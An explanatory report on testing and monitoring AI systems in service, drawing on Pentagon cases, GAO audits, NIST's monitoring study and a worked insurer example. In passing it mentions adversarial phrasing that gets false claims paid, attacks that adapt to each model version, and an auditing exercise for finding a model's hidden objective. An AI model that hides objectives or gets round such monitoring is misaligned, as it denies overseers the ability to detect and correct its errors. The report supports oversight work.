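Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them. A Defense Science Board task force later found that operators had no way to question what the system showed them when its assumptions stopped holding. Patriot had been tested for decades, so the case also shows the limits of testing before release. The tests had not covered whether crews could recognise a mistake in the time they had, and the Defense Department learned this from the shootdowns.

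Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators avoid systems they don't trust, so they may not use a model that arrives in 30 days with unknown failure modes. This practical argument should appeal to supporters of fast deployment, but Kane and Chaudhry offer no measurements to support it. Their own examples provide at least as much evidence of the opposite danger, that operators trust fluent software too much.

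The department's record since January has been mixed even by its own standard. It missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for oversight, but by August the department had missed the deadlines for all three. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August the department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini. Annett and Giordano had described the integration of Grok as planned in January. Adding a supplier takes more work than updating a model already on the network, but the seven-month gap suggests that testing rules were not the only cause of delay.

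Oversight has not caught up either. In October, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that an audit had found the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February.

### The F-35 as a precedent

The Pentagon has overlapped testing with production before, a practice officials call concurrency. It began buying production F-35 fighters in 2007, only months after the first test aircraft flew. It did so to save time, assuming that computer models had already found most of the design faults.

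Flight tests then revealed faults that the models had missed. On the version for aircraft carriers, for example, the hook that should catch a cable on deck failed in all eight early trials, and engineers had to redesign it. Each fault could require changes to aircraft the Pentagon had already bought. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office reported an estimate of about $1.7 billion for this rework. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, had called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice" in 2012. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024, after operational testing had ended. By then the manufacturer had built roughly 1,000 aircraft.

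A developer can replace a faulty AI model everywhere in a day, without taking aircraft apart, so most of the $1.7 billion has no equivalent in software. But an update does not reverse a strike that an officer approved on the old model's advice. Software also shares a second problem with the F-35. With each delivery, more squadrons, suppliers and allied governments depended on the aircraft, which made it harder to stop the programme because of a bad test result.

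Concurrency also differs from staged release in what triggers expansion. The insurer increases the assistant's share only when new evidence lowers the bound on serious errors, whereas the Pentagon increased F-35 production largely according to a schedule while testing fell behind. A rule that sets deployment at 30 days after a model's public release, regardless of what tests have found by then, follows the same pattern as the F-35.

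### Which tests can move into service

A test can wait until a system is in service if staff will notice failures, can correct them, and will see enough of them to measure while the system handles only a small share of the work. It also matters that nobody gains from causing a failure. By this standard, most questions about a system need some testing both before and after release.

| Question | Before first use | In service |
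|---|---|---|
| Can one mistake do permanent harm? | Sandbox tests and hard limits on what the system can do | Checks that the limits still work |
| Can an attacker make it fail? | Attacks by people with time to adapt | New attacks for each version and each new trick |
| Does it cope with rare emergencies? | Simulation | Comparison of the simulation with real events |
| Is it accurate enough for ordinary cases? | Replay and shadow running, for a rough estimate | Graded samples, for a precise one |
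| Do operators catch its mistakes? | Trials with real operators at working speed | Second reviews and planted errors |
| How will customers adapt to it? | Very little that anyone can test | Staged release |
| What new kinds of case will appear? | Nothing | Monitoring for drift |

The answers depend on the use as much as on the model. A clerk who asks a chatbot to summarise the rules on travel expenses can check the summary, and a mistake means a few lost minutes or a small repayment. The department could reasonably start using a new model for that work within 30 days and learn the rest from graded samples. If the same model is to propose targets, nearly everything in the middle column has to come first, yet the strategy sets the same 30 days for both uses. Kane and Chaudhry list suitable tests for targeting, including accuracy against analysts on classified operational data, attacks on the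 model repeated for every new version, and experiments on how carefully operators check proposals at the speed of a real campaign.

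## Who does the testing and who pays for it

The conditions in the claims assistant's release decision require people to grade the claims, warn the insurer before the model changes, and be able to switch the assistant off, even outside working hours. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' paper repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring, who has to repair the faults and who may act on a finding, all of which the paper lists as open questions.

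### Dividing the tasks

The insurer can begin with what each party already knows. Each party also has something that it would prefer not to notice.

| Party | Tasks | What it knows | What it is tempted to overlook | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers (the operators) | Correct wrong decisions and note why | What real claims look like and which mistakes hurt customers | Errors that they let through themselves | The assistant's reasons, and a quick way to report a fault |
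| Product team | Store records, run replays, repair faults | How the assistant works and what changed last week | Faults that would delay a release | Full records, including later outcomes |
| Independent testers | Draw samples, check grades, plant cases | Test methods, and how similar systems fail | Harm that their criteria don't cover | The same records, without having to ask the product team |
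| Vendor of the model | Announce changes, keep old versions running | Changes to the model, and faults at other customers | Faults that would cost it sales | Failed cases, without personal details |
| Authority that can stop the system | Set the triggers and act on them | How much harm the insurer will accept, and what stopping would cost | Bad news about a system it approved | Unedited results and a switch that works |

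Operators often see problems that nobody has thought to measure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* describes a dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When the program flew a real aircraft, the test pilot aboard switched it off in response to many of the new manoeuvres that had excited its developers. Josh Wallin, who wrote a report on military AI testing, says operators therefore have to be involved long before the operational test.

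Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, favors training some members of ordinary units as qualified AI testers. In wartime, an update might arrive within hours, leaving no time to send it back to a central test site. But these testers could face pressure to approve the update, because they would answer to a commander who wants the tool working that night.

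A study of transparency among AI developers, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that developers don't know how a customer uses their model unless the customer monitors that use and tells them. An insurer that never reports failures can't expect the vendor to fix them.

### Close to the work or independent of it

The National Academies committee concluded that AI needs "radically deeper" technical integration among designers, testers and operators than earlier systems did. A grader who sits with the product team hears about the partner's new form on the day it arrives, and knows which notes in the assistant's memory look suspicious. But the product manager may also decide whether that grader is promoted, which could influence how the grader marks borderline claims even if nobody cheats. If ten claims in a sample of 500 are borderline, the graders' choices can move the reported error rate from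 4% to 2%.

Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, but they see less of the operation. A participant in one of the workshops complained that third-party evaluations are "often one-off events", and another asked why anyone should trust a company's internal compliance checks when so many have failed. The insurer can keep its graders inside the operation and have people who don't depend on the product team check their work, through a separate reporting line, independent regrading or outside access to the records.

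### Separate reporting lines

In the simplest arrangement, the graders report to the insurer's head of risk, who gains nothing when the assistant looks good. The Pentagon's operational test office applies the same idea on a larger scale. Congress created it in 1983, and the president nominates its director and the Senate confirms the choice, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, so a general cannot simply suppress a test result he or she dislikes.

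The National Academies committee wanted something similar for AI in the Air Force. It found that nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to change how the whole department tests AI. The commander of a test group already served as the chief of AI testing too, but lacked that authority. The committee proposed a general or senior civilian with experience in both AI and testing, who would report to the secretary and have money and staff. It advised against giving the job to the department's data and AI chief, because testing requires its own expertise.

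The committee cited as a precedent an earlier National Academies study that had urged the Air Force to put one person in charge of experimentation. The Air Force appointed a four-star general, and the committee judged the result a great success. This supports giving one person clear responsibility and authority, but it is little evidence about independence, since the general's job was to promote experiments rather than to deliver unwelcome findings.

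A reporting line protects testers only while they have enough people and data. On 27 May 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ordered its contractor support to end within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that were not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

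The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Other sources give different figures for the period before the order. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Military Times, 2025) gives 82 civilians, and a critical letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) gives 126 authorised posts. On any of these counts, the order cut the civilian staff by more than 60%.

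The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even with this cut and the partial recovery in staffing, each authorised civilian post now covers 3.8 programmes, up from 3.0. The department's manual requires operational testing of AI to continue while a system is in service, so each AI programme should need the office's attention for longer than before.

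The letter quotes further findings from GAO. Staff took on more programmes, some in kinds of warfare they didn't know well. They could not reach the central store of test data for about two months because the order had ended support from the contractor that ran it. The office also lost most of its senior civilians, whose rank had put it on a more equal footing with the officers who run weapons programmes. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the auditors warned weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". This warning is a judgement about risk, and undocumented shortfalls are hard to count afterwards.

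Congress has since required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. The letter's signatories say the department is not meeting this requirement and has never produced the analysis behind the cuts.

### Unfilled posts at the Pentagon's AI office

The Pentagon has a second group of overseers, the Responsible AI Division, in the office that leads its work on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes the division's job as building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio reported that the division had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

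EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials told GAO the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. A council that brings together the parts of the department working on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and it still has no charter. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The department has accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

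GAO also asked ten military services and agencies about one AI use each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether they would, even though they had months to prepare an answer. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February, so ten selected cases can't show how common this uncertainty is.

The AI office's reporting line also changed. Until August 2025, the office answered to the deputy secretary of defence, and it now answers to the under secretary for research and engineering. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, says the move lets it deliver AI much more quickly. The move may well do that, but it also places the division that checks AI further from the top, under an official responsible for producing new technology.

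### Regrading a sample, and letting outsiders look

Independent regrading costs less than a new department and measures the bias directly. Suppose the product team's graders checked 500 claims this week, and the assistant made errors in 20 of them. The graders passed ten of those errors as borderline, so the team reports an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 4%. Staff from the risk department then regrade 50 of the 500 claims, chosen at random, without seeing the first grades.

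They would expect to find two errors, one of which the team had passed. One disagreement proves nothing, and in about one week out of three they would find none of the passed errors. But after ten weeks they would have regraded 500 claims and found about 20 errors, of which the team had recorded only ten. Honest disagreements should go in both directions, so it is a warning if the team's grades favour the assistant every time. The regraders could also be stricter than the team, so a third person should settle the disputed claims.

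The insurer already needs two people to grade some of the same claims to learn how consistent its graders are. If the second person comes from outside the product team, the same 50 grades also provide an independent check on the team's grading. The regraders should choose which claims to regrade only after the team has submitted its grades. They should also compare the list of claims with the payment system, because a team could improve its figures by leaving awkward claims out of the sample.

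Regrading doesn't help if the whole company benefits from a flattering result. In that case, a regulator, an auditor or a university group can check the records if it gets enough of them. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

Full access is hard to obtain. Claims contain medical and financial details, and the vendor may treat the workings of its model as a trade secret. Even large customers have this problem. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent told GAO that the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency. Access can also end, as it did when the Pentagon's test office took down its public reports. According to the letter to Hegseth, the law requires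 an unclassified version of any report that the office restricts.

Regrading is the best place for the insurer to start, since it takes a few hours a week and produces a number. The separate reporting line then protects the people who have to announce that number. Outside access takes more effort, but it is worthwhile where customers can't easily detect harm themselves, such as when the assistant wrongly marks a claim as suspicious.

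### What practitioners told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published Rao and colleagues' paper in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The researchers first drafted a set of categories from 23 papers. In April and May 2025 they held one workshop for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for a consortium of companies and researchers. They extended their reading to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop participants' comments. They arrived at six categories of monitoring, which this table applies to the insurer with examples and owners.

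| Kind | What it checks | Example at the insurer | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The error rate on graded claims | Graders outside the product team |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Outages and slow answers | Product team |
| Human factors | Whether people understand the outputs and find them good | Whether handlers read the assistant's reasons | Handlers and independent testers |
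| Security | Weakness to attack and misuse | Phrases that get false claims paid | Fraud investigators and the vendor |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Whether the insurer keeps records long enough | Lawyers and auditors |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's welfare | Whether poorer districts wait longer for help | A regulator with data from many insurers |

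Human factors made up a larger share of participants' comments than of the papers, which dealt more with security. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected how people work with these systems.

The paper sorts the problems common to all six kinds into five groups: methods and tools, visibility into AI systems, the pace of change, incentives, and resources. Participants said that monitoring lacks standards and that it is often unclear what to measure. They also struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to monitor every new feature properly.

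Money and skilled people are in short supply. Participants said monitoring is expensive, especially when agents perform long tasks or a person has to check the output. Organisations may avoid it for that reason, and customers may be unwilling to pay extra for it. Participants also described trouble hiring experts and training existing staff. An organisation without skilled staff may monitor the wrong things and become overconfident.

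Commercial incentives often discourage testing and reporting. Companies compete on speed, and one that reports an incident may expose itself to lawsuits while its rivals stay silent. One participant said that organisations can also take months to approve a study, even one exempt from the usual review of research on people. The same pressures limit information sharing, which the paper treats as part of visibility. Privacy promises can prevent a company from sharing its logs, incident databases use different criteria, and participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

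This is useful evidence about what practitioners worry about, but it can't show how common each problem is. The organisers invited people who already worked on monitoring, and they relied on notes instead of recordings. The attendance figures in the appendix add up to 216, although the paper gives a total of over 250.

### A grading budget

The insurer can work out what its own monitoring would cost. Suppose it grades 500 claims a week at ten minutes each, and an hour of a grader's or analyst's time costs $50 including overheads.

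| Task | Hours a week | Cost a week |
|---|---|---|
| Grading 500 claims | 83.3 | $4,170 |
| Regrading 50 of them independently | 8.3 | $420 |
| Settling six disagreements at 20 minutes each | 2.0 | $100 |
| Investigating alarms, four a year at 40 hours each | 3.1 | $150 |
| Drawing samples, maintaining the software and reporting | 20.0 | $1,000 |
| Total | 116.7 | $5,840 |

The checking takes about three full-time employees and costs roughly $300,000 a year, or 29 cents per claim. Sorting all 20,000 claims by hand would take about 1,670 hours a week, so the checking uses about 7% of the labour the assistant can save. Each extra minute spent grading a claim adds about nine hours a week.

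A model grader can reduce the cost of grading. At the ratio in the earlier example, combining about 280 human grades with a model's grades is as precise as using 500 human grades alone, which saves 37 hours, or about $1,830, a week. The insurer saves money overall if the model costs less than about nine cents for each of the 20,000 claims.

Testing costs small organisations more per case, because they need almost as large a sample as large organisations do. An insurer with 2,000 claims a week would have to grade about 400 of them to match the precision of the larger company. With the other testing tasks unchanged, it would spend about 100 hours a week, or $2.50 per claim, to check an assistant that replaces only 167 hours of sorting. It could save 50 hours by grading 100 claims a week and judging the combined results every four weeks, but a bad update could then run for a month before anyone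 noticed.

If grading comes out of the product manager's budget, a manager who is short of money can cut it without any visible harm, because fewer grades mean fewer recorded errors. The insurer can prevent this by charging the claims department 29 cents per claim and giving the money to the head of risk.

Buyers tend to forget such costs at the start. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials on an Army AI project saw government buyers count the price of training a model but overlook the infrastructure it needs for years afterwards. But evaluation can also save money. The US Department of Veterans Affairs retired a suicide prevention tool after finding that it didn't improve on existing ones enough to justify its price. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, tests new versions of AI models partly to see whether they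 are worth their often much higher prices.

### What the contract has to say

An insurer that rents its model can run only the tests its contract permits. GAO studied 13 federal AI purchases, too few to represent the rest, and found that several agencies had learned of such limits too late. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) were in a hurry and used an existing contract to buy an AI tool that helps towns plan for disasters. The contract did not let them require the vendor to keep testing the tool after the purchase. On another project, FEMA could not share a model's damage assessments with other federal and state agencies, because it hadn't bought the rights to the data.

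Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, began without well-defined requirements because officials wanted it quickly. They later found that they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliveries, and they have been adding performance requirements to newer contracts.

| Subject | What the buyer should get |
|---|---|
| Logs | Every input, output, tool call, setting and version number, in a form that the buyer can export and keep until its claims have closed |
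| Notice of updates | 30 days' warning of any change to the model, its settings or its standing instructions, with a description; immediate notice of urgent security repairs |
| Old versions | The previous version for 60 days after an update, for comparison and rollback |
| Right to test | Permission to test at any time, including simulated attacks and planted cases, and to bring in outside testers |
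| Results | Freedom to show the findings to regulators, auditors and other customers |
| Test cases | A ban on the vendor's seeing them or training on them |
| Performance | An error rate that the vendor must meet, the method of measuring it, and a refund or exit if it fails |
| Faults elsewhere | Prompt notice when another customer finds a fault that could affect the buyer |

The term on test cases follows M-25-22, a US government memorandum on buying AI. The memorandum tells agencies to evaluate systems on data that the vendor can't access and that are as close as possible to the data in real use. If the insurer runs its test cases through the vendor's servers, the vendor receives them, so the contract also has to limit what the vendor stores.

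A single insurer may have little power to change a large developer's standard terms. Buyers can negotiate together, as the General Services Administration does for federal agencies, or favor vendors that already give notice of updates and keep old versions available. If no vendor will keep an old version available, the insurer can consider a model whose weights it can download and run itself. It would then control every update but would need staff to maintain the system.

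### Legal duties to monitor

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them in service. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must have a documented monitoring system that is proportionate to the risks. It must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout the system's lifetime, to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation that authorities can inspect.

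These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 72 sets no sample size, error rate or frequency of testing, so those choices fall to the provider, and it doesn't require independent grading. The provider also depends on its customers for much of the data. A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions, report risks and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The kitchen-fire claim took three months to settle, but a disputed claim could easily take longer than six.

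The Act may not cover the claims assistant. Its list includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but does not mention AI that sorts fire damage claims. An insurer could therefore have a legal duty to monitor the model that sets its health premiums, but no duty under Article 72 to monitor the one that determines how long a homeless family waits.

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers US federal agencies. Its strictest rules concern "high-impact" AI, which GAO summarises as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights and safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and then monitor them. The monitoring should detect changes in the system, its data and the setting in which people use it, and it includes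 periodic human review where feasible. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and they must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply.

Like Article 72, the memorandum does not specify how many cases to grade, how often, or what error rate is too high. The phrase "where feasible" gives a busy agency some leeway, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system with a written explanation. Agencies mostly judge their own compliance. The memorandum imposes no duties on private companies and excludes national security systems, so it does not require anyone to measure how often Maven identifies the wrong target.
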